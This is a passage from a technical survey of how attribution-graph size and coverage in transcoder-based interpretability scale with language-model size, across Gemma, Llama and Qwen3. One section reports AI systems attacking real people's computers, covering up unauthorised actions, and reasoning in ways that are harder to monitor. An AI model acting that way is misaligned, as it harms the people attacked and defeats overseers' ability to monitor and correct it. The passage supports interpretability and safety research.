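| Sentiment | 568 | 401 | 1.42 | 377 (layer 21) | 280 (layer 15) |
| Reasoning | 734 | 578 | 1.27 | 325 (layer 15) | 321 (layer 9) |
| Truthfulness | 487 | 371 | 1.31 | 358 (layer 14) | 23 (layer 1) |

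Gemma's pruned graphs have 27% to 42% more nodes than Llama's, again a smaller difference than the one in depth. This gap is larger than the 24% gap in raw features, so there is no sign that pruning keeps a smaller share of the larger model's graph. The evidence is thin, however, because the raw and pruned counts come from different prompts, the models belong to different families, and their CLTs have different widths. The type of prompt also affects node count more than the choice of model does. In both models, graphs for reasoning prompts have at least 50% more nodes than those for truthfulness prompts.

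The probe graphs give a rough test of how depth affects graph size within a single model, because a graph that ends at layer 14 can't include features from later layers. In Llama, a probe at layer 1 gives a graph of 23 nodes, and one at layer 9 gives 321. In Gemma, the count ranges from 325 to 377 between layers 14 and 22, with no clear trend. Most nodes therefore seem to come from the first half of the model, which fits other evidence that CLTs often concentrate their features in early layers. But each row is for a different concept, so differences between the prompts could hide an effect of depth.

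Palit and colleagues also compared probe graphs for neighbouring layers. On one representative prompt per concept, the overlap settled at about 0.9 (1 would mean identical sets of features) by the middle layers. That allows the set of features to grow by up to about 11% from one layer to the next. They also found that edges accumulate faster than nodes at layers where the probe is more accurate. They were comparing layers of the same model, so this doesn't show that edges grow faster than nodes as models get larger.

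A graph depends on its target as much as on its prompt, so its reported size is meaningful only if the target is known. On Gemma's toxicity prompts, the graph for the model's output and the graph for the probe share only about 166 nodes. When Palit and colleagues switched off the features found only in the output graph, the model's next token changed every time, while the probe's score barely changed. Switching off the features found only in the probe graph cut the score by 60% and never changed the next token.

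The count may also depend on whether the model gets the answer right. He and colleagues found that the number of active features differed by about half a standard deviation between correct and incorrect lines of code. Small models make more mistakes than large ones, so unless a comparison across sizes accounts for accuracy, an effect of errors could look like an effect of size.

Neither Hanna and colleagues nor Palit and colleagues report a graph for Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model that would be a natural next step up from Gemma-2-2B in the same family. Hanna and colleagues also list no transcoders for it. The compute needed to train CLTs is one obstacle.

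### How wide and sparse the open transcoders are

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the L0 values below on web text, at one layer two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Transcoders | Features per layer | L0 at the measured layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, CLT | 16,000 | 9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CLT | 33,000 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, PLT | 131,000 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrower PLT | 33,000 | 52 |
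| Llama 3.1 8B, wider PLT | 131,000 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 1B to 27B, sparser PLTs | 262,000 | 41 to 47 |
| Gemma 3 1B and 4B, denser PLTs | 262,000 | 148 and 154 |
| Qwen3 1.7B to 14B, PLT | 164,000 | 19 to 56 |

The denser Gemma 3 transcoders have about 3.3 times the L0 of the sparser ones for the same models. This is a larger change in L0 than occurs across the whole Qwen3 series from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. If the Gemma ratio holds in every layer, switching from the sparser set to the denser one gives about 3.3 times as many feature nodes and 11 times as many possible edges. Widening a dictionary doesn't necessarily raise L0. The two Llama 3.1 8B transcoders differ fourfold in width but have almost the same L0, because both keep a fixed number of features per token.

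Llama-3.2-1B is the only model in the table with an L0 for both types of transcoder. At the measured layer, the PLT has 32 active features per token and the CLT has seven. Multiplying by the model's 16 layers gives totals of 512 and 112 per token. The PLT total is plausible, because PLTs for GPT-2 small had similar numbers of active features in every layer. The CLT total is almost certainly too low, because Chen and colleagues counted 4,188 features on prompts of about 16 tokens, or roughly 260 per token. The CLT probably has many more active features in its early layers than at the measured one. Using 512 and 260 features per token, a PLT graph for this model would have about twice as many feature nodes as a CLT graph, compared with a four- or fivefold difference at the measured layer.

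*CLT-Forge* describes a newer CLT for Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features per layer, which took 17 hours to train on eight H100 GPUs. Its L0 fell below 100 a third of the way through training and kept falling, but the paper doesn't give a final value or state whether the figure is per layer or a total. It appears to be per layer, because the paper compares it with a threshold that depends on the width of one layer's dictionary. In that case, the CLT could have had up to 1,600 active features per token at that point, rather than up to 100. The paper also says that graphs can quickly grow to hundreds of nodes, but gives no counts for its own graphs.

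Training CLTs also requires a lot of storage. The activations for this one, from a model with only a billion parameters, would have taken about 20 terabytes uncompressed. That helps explain why the larger open models have PLTs instead.

### The Qwen3 series

Hanna and Ameisen studied the closest thing to a size series, five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five have PLTs from the same group, with 163,840 features per layer. The table adds the models' published dimensions and the measurements by Shabalin and Piotrowski, who did not measure the 0.6B model.

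| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 28 | 28 | 36 | 36 | 40 |
| Dimensions of the residual stream | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,560 | 4,096 | 5,120 |
| Dictionary features per dimension (derived) | 160 | 80 | 64 | 40 | 32 |
| L0 at one layer | | 19 | 35 | 44 | 56 |
| Share of that layer's dictionary ever active | | 85% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| Tokens needed to reach 7,500 features (derived) | | 15 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

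The 0.6B and 1.7B models have the same number of layers, as do the 4B and 8B models, so comparing the models within each pair separates the effect of width from that of depth. From 4B to 8B, the residual stream becomes 60% wider and L0 rises by 26%, so a wider model can have more active features even with no extra layers. From 1.7B to 4B, the residual stream becomes only 25% wider, but L0 rises by 84%. Width alone is unlikely to explain that increase, and the rest could come from the eight extra layers or from differences in how the transcoders were trained.

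The fixed dictionary size further complicates the comparison. The 1.7B transcoder has 80 features per residual stream dimension and the 14B transcoder has 32, so the larger model has a smaller dictionary relative to its width. The 14B model also uses nearly all of its features. Its average feature in use is active on about one token in 2,900, compared with one in 7,400 for the 1.7B model. Each token in the larger model may involve more concepts, or the features may be broader because the dictionary is too small to split them into narrower ones.

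The L0 figures might understate the growth. The larger models' graphs have more active features but lower replacement scores, so describing the larger models as completely as the smaller ones would probably take even more features.

### How the 7,500-feature cap hides growth

The software that builds Hanna and Ameisen's graphs first runs a backward pass from each output node and uses the resulting edge weights to estimate each feature's influence. It then runs backward passes from the most influential features, recalculating influence at intervals because each pass can reveal indirect effects. It stops after 7,500 features and leaves out the rest.

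Suppose the cap is three features, and the output takes 0.5 of its input from feature a, 0.3 from b and 0.2 from c. The software processes a first. Feature a takes 0.8 of its input from a fourth feature, d, so d's influence is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. This is more than b's, so d comes next. If d gets all its input from a token, the software adds b and stops. The graph contains a, d and b but not c, even though c has a direct edge to the output.

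Since two features share at most one edge, the largest possible number of edges between 7,500 features is

$$\frac{7{,}500 \times 7{,}499}{2} \approx 28.1 \text{ million}$$

at any depth. The practical limit is about half that on all but the shortest prompts, because the order of layers and tokens rules out many pairs.

One of Hanna and Ameisen's example prompts has about 19 tokens. The next table gives the estimated size of its graph in four of the models, assuming that every layer in a model has the L0 measured at one layer and that the features kept are evenly spread.

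| Derived counts, 19 tokens | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature nodes without a cap | 10,100 | 23,900 | 30,100 | 42,600 |
| Share of features the cap keeps | 74% | 31% | 25% | 18% |
| Possible edges without a cap | 26 million | 147 million | 232 million | 465 million |
| Possible edges with the cap | 14 million | 14 million | 14 million | 14 million |

On prompts this long, the cap removes all the growth, and a count of nodes before pruning would simply return 7,500 for every model.

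Even after pruning, a graph may be smaller than it would have been without the cap, because the 80% rule applies to the total influence in the capped graph, which excludes features beyond the cap. The difference should be small if the missing features have very little influence, as Hanna and Ameisen expect, but it could be larger in the 14B model, where the cap removes about four-fifths of the features.

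The cap limits memory use and computing time. At four bytes per weight, a full table of edge weights between 7,500 features takes about 225 megabytes, while one for 100,000 features takes 40 gigabytes. With the cap, building a graph takes seconds for the 0.6B model and a minute or two for the 14B model.

*CodeCircuit* caps its graphs at 8,192 features, which allows at most 33.6 million edges between features. A 50-token piece of code would reach the cap with just over six active features per layer and token, so most of that study's graphs have probably hit it. The limit is tighter for graphs that include images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* caps graphs for Gemma 3 4B at 7,500 features. The model represents an image as 256 tokens, which leaves room for less than one feature per layer and token.

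Shabalin and Piotrowski built up to 200 graphs for each of nine sets of transcoders, or 90 for the two largest models. Their cap of 100,000 should rarely matter, so these graphs could show how raw size grows in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, but the paper reports the kinds of features they contain and not the number. The pruned versions can't show growth because the researchers kept the 10, 25 or 100 most influential features per token, which gives 200, 500 or 2,000 feature nodes for a 20-token prompt in every model.

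### Planning features at different sizes

A capped graph can still show changes in what a model computes. Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning features, which represent a word before the model outputs it. In their main test, a model continues a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To end with "an accountant", it has to output "an" before the noun. The test has 458 such descriptions, of which 105 require "an".

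The researchers classed a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the intended noun or had that noun in five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly. They plotted the average number of planning features on the "an" prompts for each model but described the results in words without stating the averages.

| Model | Planning features when the model is right | When it is wrong | Performance on "an" prompts |
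| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Very few overall | Very few overall | Always choose "a" |
| 4B and 8B | Many | Notably fewer | Improves with size |
| 14B | Many | Slightly fewer | Right more than 80% of the time |

The features affect the choice of article. Switching them off made "an" less likely on prompts where the model had been right, and multiplying their activations by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. Multiplying the activations of randomly chosen features didn't make "an" more likely. Interventions on prompts that need "a" had almost no effect, probably because "a" is the models' default.

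Only a small share of the influence in these graphs passes through planning features. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the rest passes through features that promote an article of either kind. The number of planning features could therefore grow with model size without changing the total number of nodes much.

The pattern also depends on the task. In a Spanish version that requires "el" or "la", the researchers found few planning features in any of the models. In sentences that require "is" or "are", planning features were more common when the answer was a small number, especially 1. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models lack features for larger numbers or the transcoders fail to capture them. The smallest models may also plan in ways their transcoders miss, but they fail the task, which makes it more likely that they lack the features.

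Rhyming couplets gave weaker evidence of the same trend. Graphs for larger models more often contained a feature that promotes a particular rhyming word before the model reaches it, but such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

### A comparison without a cap

The Qwen3 models would allow a much cleaner test of how model size affects graphs. They share a tokenizer, so a prompt has the same number of tokens in every model. A researcher could choose short prompts that all five models complete correctly and build the full graph for each prompt on each model. An eight-token prompt on the 14B model would have about 18,000 feature nodes, judging by the measured L0, and its table of edge weights would be about 1.3 gigabytes. If computing time grows with the number of backward passes, each graph would take at most about five minutes.

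Comparing Qwen3 0.6B with 1.7B, and 4B with 8B, would show how width affects graph size when depth is fixed. If only depth mattered, the two models in each pair would have graphs of the same size. Comparing 1.7B with 4B would give a rough estimate of the effect of depth, because the number of layers rises from 28 to 36 while the residual stream widens by only a quarter. That estimate would still need to be corrected for the added width, using the results from the equal-depth pairs.

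The existing transcoders aren't ideal for this, because they have the same dictionary size in every model and their accuracy varies. The researcher could train two new sets with matched reconstruction errors, one with equal dictionary sizes and the other with dictionary sizes proportional to the residual stream's width, to show how much dictionary size matters. For each graph, the researcher would need to report how many features are active in each layer, how many nodes remain after 80% pruning, and how many edges exceed a cut-off relative to each target's total input.

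A first version would take less work, because Shabalin and Piotrowski already have graphs for the Qwen3 8B and 14B models made with Hanna and colleagues' transcoders. Their 1.7B graphs use transcoders from another group. Running the same prompts through the 4B model and publishing the node counts would allow a comparison between the 4B and 8B models, which have the same number of layers.

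## How much computation the graphs leave unexplained in larger models

A node count means little without a measure of coverage, because a graph can be small when the transcoder misses much of the model's computation. Error nodes represent whatever the features fail to reproduce. Each MLP has one error node per token regardless of the size of the error, so the node count doesn't increase when the transcoder misses more.

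Suppose an output depends equally on ten concepts, all represented at the same layer and token. If the transcoder has a feature for each concept, the graph has ten feature nodes and an error node with no effect. If the transcoder has features for only four, the graph has four feature nodes and an error node that supplies 60% of the output's input. The second graph has fewer than half as many nodes as the first, for the same model and prompt. If a transcoder had no active features, the 18-layer model's graph for a ten-token prompt would have about 180 nodes, a sixth of the usual number, and would explain almost nothing.

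Pruning can shrink a poorly explained graph further. The default rule keeps the nodes that make up 80% of the total influence, and influential error nodes count toward that 80%, which leaves a smaller share for features.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a user writes a request for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so a reader can't trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder probably performs poorly because the prompt is so unlike ordinary text.

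*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows the same effect in a more controlled experiment. The researchers edited a language model's weights to change one fact, then built graphs with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on the unedited model. On prompts about the changed fact, the replacement score (the share of influence that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes) fell by a median of about 0.3. Completeness fell by only about 0.06, and neither score changed much on prompts about related facts. The model's size had not changed, so the drop came from computation that the transcoder had no features for. Training the CLT further on the edited model's activations over general text did not restore the score, perhaps because such text rarely involves the edited fact.

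### Replacement scores in Gemma 3 and Qwen3

Shabalin and Piotrowski report replacement scores for graphs they built on short prompts, using up to 200 prompts for each set of transcoders. The transcoders cover several model sizes in two families, and all those in the table are per-layer transcoders (PLTs).

| Model | Layers | L0 at one layer | Dictionary features per residual stream dimension (derived) | Median replacement score (measured) |
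| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 45 | 228 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 47 | 102 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 47 | 68 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 41 | 49 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | | | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 44 | 40 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 0.40 |

The larger models in both families have lower scores. The share of influence from error nodes rises from 38% to 51% in Gemma 3 and from 40% to 60% in Qwen3.

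The Qwen3 1.7B transcoders come from a different group, so the best comparison in that family is between the 8B and 14B models. The 14B model's transcoder had 27% more active features per token at the measured layer, yet the model's graphs explain less of its computation.

Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 transcoders have 262,000 features per layer at every model size, although the 27B model's residual stream is 4.7 times as wide as the 1B model's and it has three times as many neurons per layer. The number of features active at least once at the measured layer was also nearly the same, at about 193,000 in the 1B model and 194,000 in the 27B model. The larger models could therefore have lower scores because their transcoders have too few features.

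Depth could also lower the score. In a simplified graph where every path has $n$ edges and each step back from the output has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of landing on an error node, the replacement score is

$$R = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If paths are 3.7 edges long, the average in one PLT graph for the 18-layer model, the Gemma scores imply a 12% chance of error per step in the 1B model and 18% in the 27B model. A 12% chance with paths of about 5.5 edges would explain the 27B model's score equally well. Completeness scores would help distinguish these explanations, because completeness in this simplified graph depends only on the chance of error per step.

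The measurements don't fit a simple rule based on either depth or dictionary size. The 27B model has 14 more layers than the 12B model, and its dictionary is more than a quarter smaller relative to the model's width, but its score is only 0.01 lower. Shabalin and Piotrowski also report a score of 0.66 for both Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, although the Gemma model has ten more layers.

The choice of prompts may account for some of the decline. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept prompts on which the model's top prediction was correct but not too confident. If they applied this filter to each model separately, the prompts for larger models would have excluded some easy ones and included some that the smaller models get wrong. Harder prompts could involve more computation that the transcoders miss.

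The node cap is a less likely cause. Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm builds a graph outward from the output and treats features it hasn't yet traced as errors, so a tight cap can make coverage look worse. Hanna and Ameisen's limit of 7,500 features could have this effect in large models, but Shabalin and Piotrowski's limit of 100,000 should rarely matter on prompts this short.

### Reconstruction errors in the Anthropic models

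The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku reconstructed MLP outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model. Haiku's CLT had the higher error even though it had three times as many features and 2.7 times as many active on each token.

These percentages understate the gaps in a graph. If they measure squared error, as is usual, the missing vector is about 34% as long as the typical MLP output in the 18-layer model and 47% in Haiku (the square roots of 0.115 and 0.217). Edge weights depend on the vectors themselves, not their squares. This helps explain how a CLT with an error of 11.5% produced a graph with a replacement score of only 0.61 on the prompt about examiner interviews.

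Reconstruction error is still an imperfect measure of how much the missing computation affects the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski reduced the error without bringing the replacement model's predictions any closer to the original's. Some of what Haiku's CLT fails to reconstruct may therefore have little effect on the next token.

Larger dictionaries would probably reduce the amount of unexplained computation, but with diminishing returns. In the 18-layer model, each increase in dictionary size improved the graphs' replacement and completeness scores by less than the one before.

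### How errors build up over layers

In a replacement model without error terms, each layer passes an imperfect output to the next. The next layer's features take input from a residual stream that differs from those the transcoder was trained on, which can cause further errors. Deeper models have more layers over which these errors can build up.

The local replacement model's error terms make it match the original model on the original prompt, but they are constants. If a researcher changes a feature, the computation hidden in the error terms would respond in the original model but stay fixed in the local replacement model, so the change has different downstream effects in the two models.

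Ameisen and colleagues measured this disagreement with faithfulness tests on the 18-layer model. They changed the residual stream at a single token by altering an earlier feature, adding the direction that a feature reads, or adding a random direction. They froze the attention patterns in both models.

One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two effects of equal size with that similarity would have a squared error of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so the figures are consistent with effects that differ somewhat in direction but not in size. Over further layers, the directions drifted apart gradually, but the sizes could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors arise because the normalisation denominators are frozen and no longer adjust when the residual stream grows or shrinks.

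With larger CLTs, the predicted effects of interventions agreed slightly less with the actual effects in direction, and the errors in size were worse. Better reconstruction on ordinary text therefore doesn't guarantee that a graph will predict the results of an intervention more accurately.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related mismatch in Gemma 3 4B by comparing how a transcoder and the MLP it replaces respond to small changes in their input. At layer 22, the cosine similarity between the two responses was only about 0.3, and nearly all of that came from features that match single neurons. Even an ideal transcoder would have a similarity below 1, because a few dozen active features can't reproduce an MLP's full response. But the result suggests that a replacement score can overstate how much of the mechanism a graph captures, because the score counts influence through a feature as explained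 even if the feature responds differently from the MLP.

Graphs can still be useful for predicting effects over short distances. In the case studies, suppressing a group of features usually had the expected effect on later groups and on the output. However, Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activations, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. They suspect the features capture only part of each mechanism. They ran the layer-by-layer tests on the 18-layer model, so we don't know how quickly the errors would build up in a 60-layer model.

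### What graphs of equal coverage might look like

If L0 is similar at every layer, Gemma 3 27B has about 2.2 times as many raw feature nodes as the 1B model on the same prompt. Those nodes and the direct paths from the prompt account for 49% of the influence in the larger model and 62% in the smaller one. The larger model would probably need more active features to reach 62%, so graphs with equal coverage would differ in size more than the reported graphs do.

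How much larger the 27B model's graph would need to be to match the 1B model's score depends on how quickly extra features improve coverage. Suppose each doubling of L0 removed a fifth of the influence that traces back to error nodes. The 27B model would then need about 2.5 times its current L0. It would have 5.4 times as many feature nodes as the 1B model, up from 2.2 times now, and about 30 times as many possible edges, up from 4.8. If each doubling removed half of that influence, the 27B model would have only 2.9 times as many feature nodes and 8.7 times as many possible edges. Both rates are made up, but they show how sensitive the comparison is to coverage.

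A wider dictionary might also improve coverage without adding nodes. In the 18-layer model, reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew, while L0 stayed roughly level. If the same happened in Gemma 3 27B, a wider dictionary could explain more of the model with a graph of about the same size. In Haiku, however, L0 rose with dictionary size until Ameisen and colleagues increased the sparsity penalty. Larger models probably need bigger graphs for equal coverage, but the published scores can't show how much bigger.

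Researchers could run a first test on the graphs that Shabalin and Piotrowski already have. Using prompts that every model completes correctly, they would remove the least influential features from each graph, counting the removed features as errors, until the replacement score falls to a common value such as 0.3. The number of nodes left would show how large a graph must be to give the same partial explanation of each model. It wouldn't show how many features are needed to explain what is now in the error nodes.

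A second test could use Google DeepMind's denser transcoders, which have about 3.3 times the L0 of the sparser ones in the 1B and 4B models. If that ratio holds for the 27B model, an eight-token prompt would have about 67,000 feature nodes, below the 100,000 cap. With scores at two values of L0 for each model, researchers could estimate the L0 at which each model would reach a score of, say, 0.6.

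The most informative test would also vary dictionary width. The 27B model would need about 1.2 million features per layer, instead of 262,000, to match the 1B model's ratio of features to residual stream dimensions. If the scores then stopped falling with model size, the small dictionaries would be the likely cause of the decline. If the scores kept falling, longer paths or more computation per token would be better explanations.

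### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Lindsey described the Anthropic team's shift from seeking complete explanations to doing research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying models at other levels of abstraction. Several of Lindsey's reasons for the change concern what safety work now needs.

One reason is that Anthropic needs interpretability to understand misbehaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. Another is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

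Lindsey also points to a growing need to investigate after something has gone wrong. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted and which parts of the context drove its decision.

These uses don't require a graph that accounts for every step. An investigator may need only the few features that explain one decision, and a monitor may need only a reliable sign of trouble. Gaps can still matter, though. As with the refused malware request, error nodes can dominate the graph for the kind of unusual prompt an investigator might have to explain.

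## Graph size when the units are neurons, attention features or whole components

A graph built from the model's own neurons needs no error nodes, because the neurons reproduce each MLP's output exactly. Researchers have also built graphs from attention features and from whole attention heads and MLPs. Comparing these graphs with transcoder graphs helps separate growth in the model's computation from growth due to the choice of unit.

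### Graphs of neurons

A raw neuron graph contains nearly every neuron in the model. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, which gives about 4.6 million neuron nodes and 5.6 trillion possible edges on a ten-token prompt. Qwen3 32B, with 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, has 3.6 times as many nodes and about 13 times as many possible edges. These counts are calculated only from the models' dimensions and the prompt's length, so they don't change with the prompt's difficulty. It is more useful to count the neurons that matter for a particular output.

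In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in Llama 3.1 8B. They froze attention and normalisation, as in a local replacement model, and also treated each neuron's activation function as multiplication by a constant. A neuron's score is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, so the score includes indirect effects through later neurons. One backward pass gives every neuron's score.

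Llama's neurons need an extra correction because each activation is the product of two values that both come from the residual stream. If the values are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, but the gradient calculation attributes 6 to each value, for a total of 12. Arora and colleagues halve the gradient at each product, so each value gets 3 and the total is 6.

One study tested neuron scores on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". It kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them eliminated almost all of it. Circuits built from sparse autoencoders, which learn features from a layer's activations instead of imitating its computation, were about the same size.

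Arora and colleagues found that, for the same model and task, circuits built from the coordinates of MLP outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits built from MLP neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the output coordinates, which mix the activations of all the neurons in an MLP.

Edges were much less sparse than nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to recover just over 80% of the model's preference. They describe this as 10% of the candidate edges, but 1,000 neurons can have at most about 500,000 edges between them, so the share was probably nearer 20%.

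Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257. They then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted those into six groups. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

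Birardi and Paulo's graph for Gemma-2-2B covers nearly the same question, so the two can be compared.

| Dallas question (measured) | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | CLT features | Neurons |
| Units left after filtering | 1,182 | 257 |
| Units in the version made by hand | 21 | 23 |
| Groups in that version | 5 | 6 |

The larger model has the smaller filtered graph, so the unit and the filtering rule must have outweighed any effect of model size. The handmade graphs are almost the same size, probably because people stop at a size they can read.

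### A larger model with a cleaner circuit

Neuron graphs need no transcoders, so researchers can build them for models that have none. *ADAG* traces the Dallas question in Qwen3 32B, which has more than twice as many parameters as the largest model that circuit-tracer handles. The paper judges the circuit "overall cleaner" than Llama 3.1 8B's, even though Qwen3 32B has more neurons. "Cleaner" here means easier to read, not fewer neurons in the circuit.

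The supernodes give some support for it. The researchers chose to divide the neurons from all the Llama questions into 64 supernodes, of which 25 appear in the Dallas graph. Repeating the experiment on Qwen3 gave 16, and Qwen3's answer depended on fewer supernodes than Llama's did. Switching off a supernode for capitals cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%, and switching off one for Austin and Dallas cut it to 2.6%. Switching off any of the other 14 left it at 99% or higher. In Llama, switching off one supernode cut the probability from 96.5% to almost nothing, and switching off another cut it to 53%. Switching off any of the rest left it between 88% and 98%.

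A fixed cut-off could make a larger model's graph look simpler even if its mechanism isn't. *ADAG* applies the 0.5% threshold to each neuron separately. If 100 neurons in a small model each contribute 0.8% of the output, they all stay in the graph, but if a larger model divides the same work among 200 neurons that contribute 0.4% each, they are all removed. The two models also come from different families and were given slightly different prompts. The result is a reason to doubt that larger models always have more complicated graphs, but it doesn't show that graphs shrink with model size.

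Graph size also depends on the task and the number of groups. For two-digit addition in Llama, the researchers set the number of supernodes to 256, and 57 of them appear in the graph for 18 + 24. Switching off any one of these 57 left 42 as the most likely answer. The computation seems to be spread over many groups that can compensate for one another.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, so transcoder graphs and neuron graphs share more nodes than one might expect. They call these copies neuron features. To qualify, the direction a feature reads and the direction it writes must each have a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding direction of a neuron.

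Neuron features make up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers for every set of transcoders tested except one, where the share is about 38%. Pruning doesn't remove them, since in Gemma 3 4B they account for 56% to 61% of these late nodes whether the researchers keep 10 or 100 features per token. They are less common in early layers, where they make up no more than a third of the nodes and tighter pruning lowers their share.

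Neuron features' share rises with model size in Gemma 3. In late layers, they make up 5.9% of the dictionary in the 1B model and 37.1% in the 27B model, and their share of all feature activations rises from 57.9% to 82.8%. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the rise in dictionary share to the fixed size of the transcoders, since a larger model has more neurons for the same number of features to match. The trend therefore depends partly on how Google DeepMind built the transcoders.

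Features that don't match neurons are less stable across training runs. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in a second transcoder trained from a different random seed, and 7,600 of those matched neurons. Graphs built from the two transcoders for the same prompt could therefore have similar numbers of nodes but contain different features.

Using neurons does not always require fewer nodes, however. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. For 76% of the 1,500 phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for the best neuron. A neuron graph may need several nodes for something that a transcoder represents with one. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's transcoders also gave higher replacement scores than neurons did, although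 top-k transcoders did not.

### Removing unnecessary attention

Edges between features on different tokens depend on attention, and a model may not need most of its attention connections. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained two models to use as few of these connections as possible. They gave each attention head an open or closed gate for every pair of tokens. Training reduced the number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss close to its original value.

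| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss before retraining | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after retraining | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Tokens per training sequence | 64 | 512 |
| Attention connections left (measured) | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Connections left per head on a full sequence (derived) | About 5 | About 580 |

The percentages don't show whether the larger model needs denser attention, because the sequences differ so much in length.

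Closed gates can remove edges from an attribution graph. If the open gates in GPT-2's 144 attention heads were scattered at random, only about 27% of token pairs would have a direct connection through at least one head. Real open gates probably cluster on certain tokens, which would lower the share. Information can also travel between two tokens through a third. Edges between features on the same token would remain.

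Draye and colleagues measured how retraining changed the size of circuits that explain 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. Across their tasks and both models, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges after retraining. For example, GPT-2 needed 61 heads to copy a string of letters before retraining and nine afterwards.

They also trained CLTs for both versions of GPT-2 and examined ten pruned attribution graphs. In the retrained model, 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs (each one head's connection between two particular tokens) accounted for 90% of an average edge, and the number of heads behind each edge fell by a factor of 3.4. These figures count the routes that contribute to an edge. An attribution graph sums those routes into one number, so its edge count falls only when every route between two features closes.

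Analyzing these routes took minutes per graph instead of hours. The retrained models predict text almost as well as the originals, so much of the dense attention in an ordinary model is probably unnecessary for its performance. Many of the weak edges in its graphs may be unnecessary too.

### Adding nodes for attention

Attention features make graphs larger, but they explain something that transcoder graphs leave out. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, introduced a public tool that builds graphs with these features for Qwen3-1.7B. The tool uses a method from OpenMOSS, an interpretability research group, which calls it a complete replacement model because it replaces both attention and MLPs with sparse features.

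An attention feature carries information from earlier tokens to a later one. For each attention feature in the graph, the tool lists the features that contributed most to the model's attention from one token to another. This could help explain what frozen attention patterns leave unexplained, such as why the model attended to the earlier "Sally" in the "Aunt Sally" example.

If each of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers had as many active attention features as transcoder features, and the attention features completely replaced the attention heads, the number of feature nodes would double. On a ten-token prompt, the number of possible edges would grow about 2.4-fold rather than fourfold. Information moving between tokens would have to pass through an attention feature, so transcoder features on different tokens would no longer have direct edges, and paths between tokens would become longer.

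Explaining why one token attends to another adds more detail. If each of the two tokens has 100 active features, 10,000 pairs of features could contribute to a single attention score. Lin and colleagues describe a panel that lists the top contributors for a selected node, so a reader doesn't have to see every pair.

### Graphs of heads and MLPs

Older research on circuits often uses whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes. An edge means that one component reads what another has written to the residual stream. The number of possible edges depends on how many layers and heads the model has. For the five Pythia models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the totals match the formula

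$$E = C^2\,\frac{L(L-1)}{2} + 2CL + 1$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $C$ is the number of components in each, counting all the heads and one MLP. The first term counts pairs of components in different layers, just as the formula for feature edges counts pairs of features. The second connects every component to the token embeddings and to the output, and the final 1 is the direct edge from the embeddings to the output.

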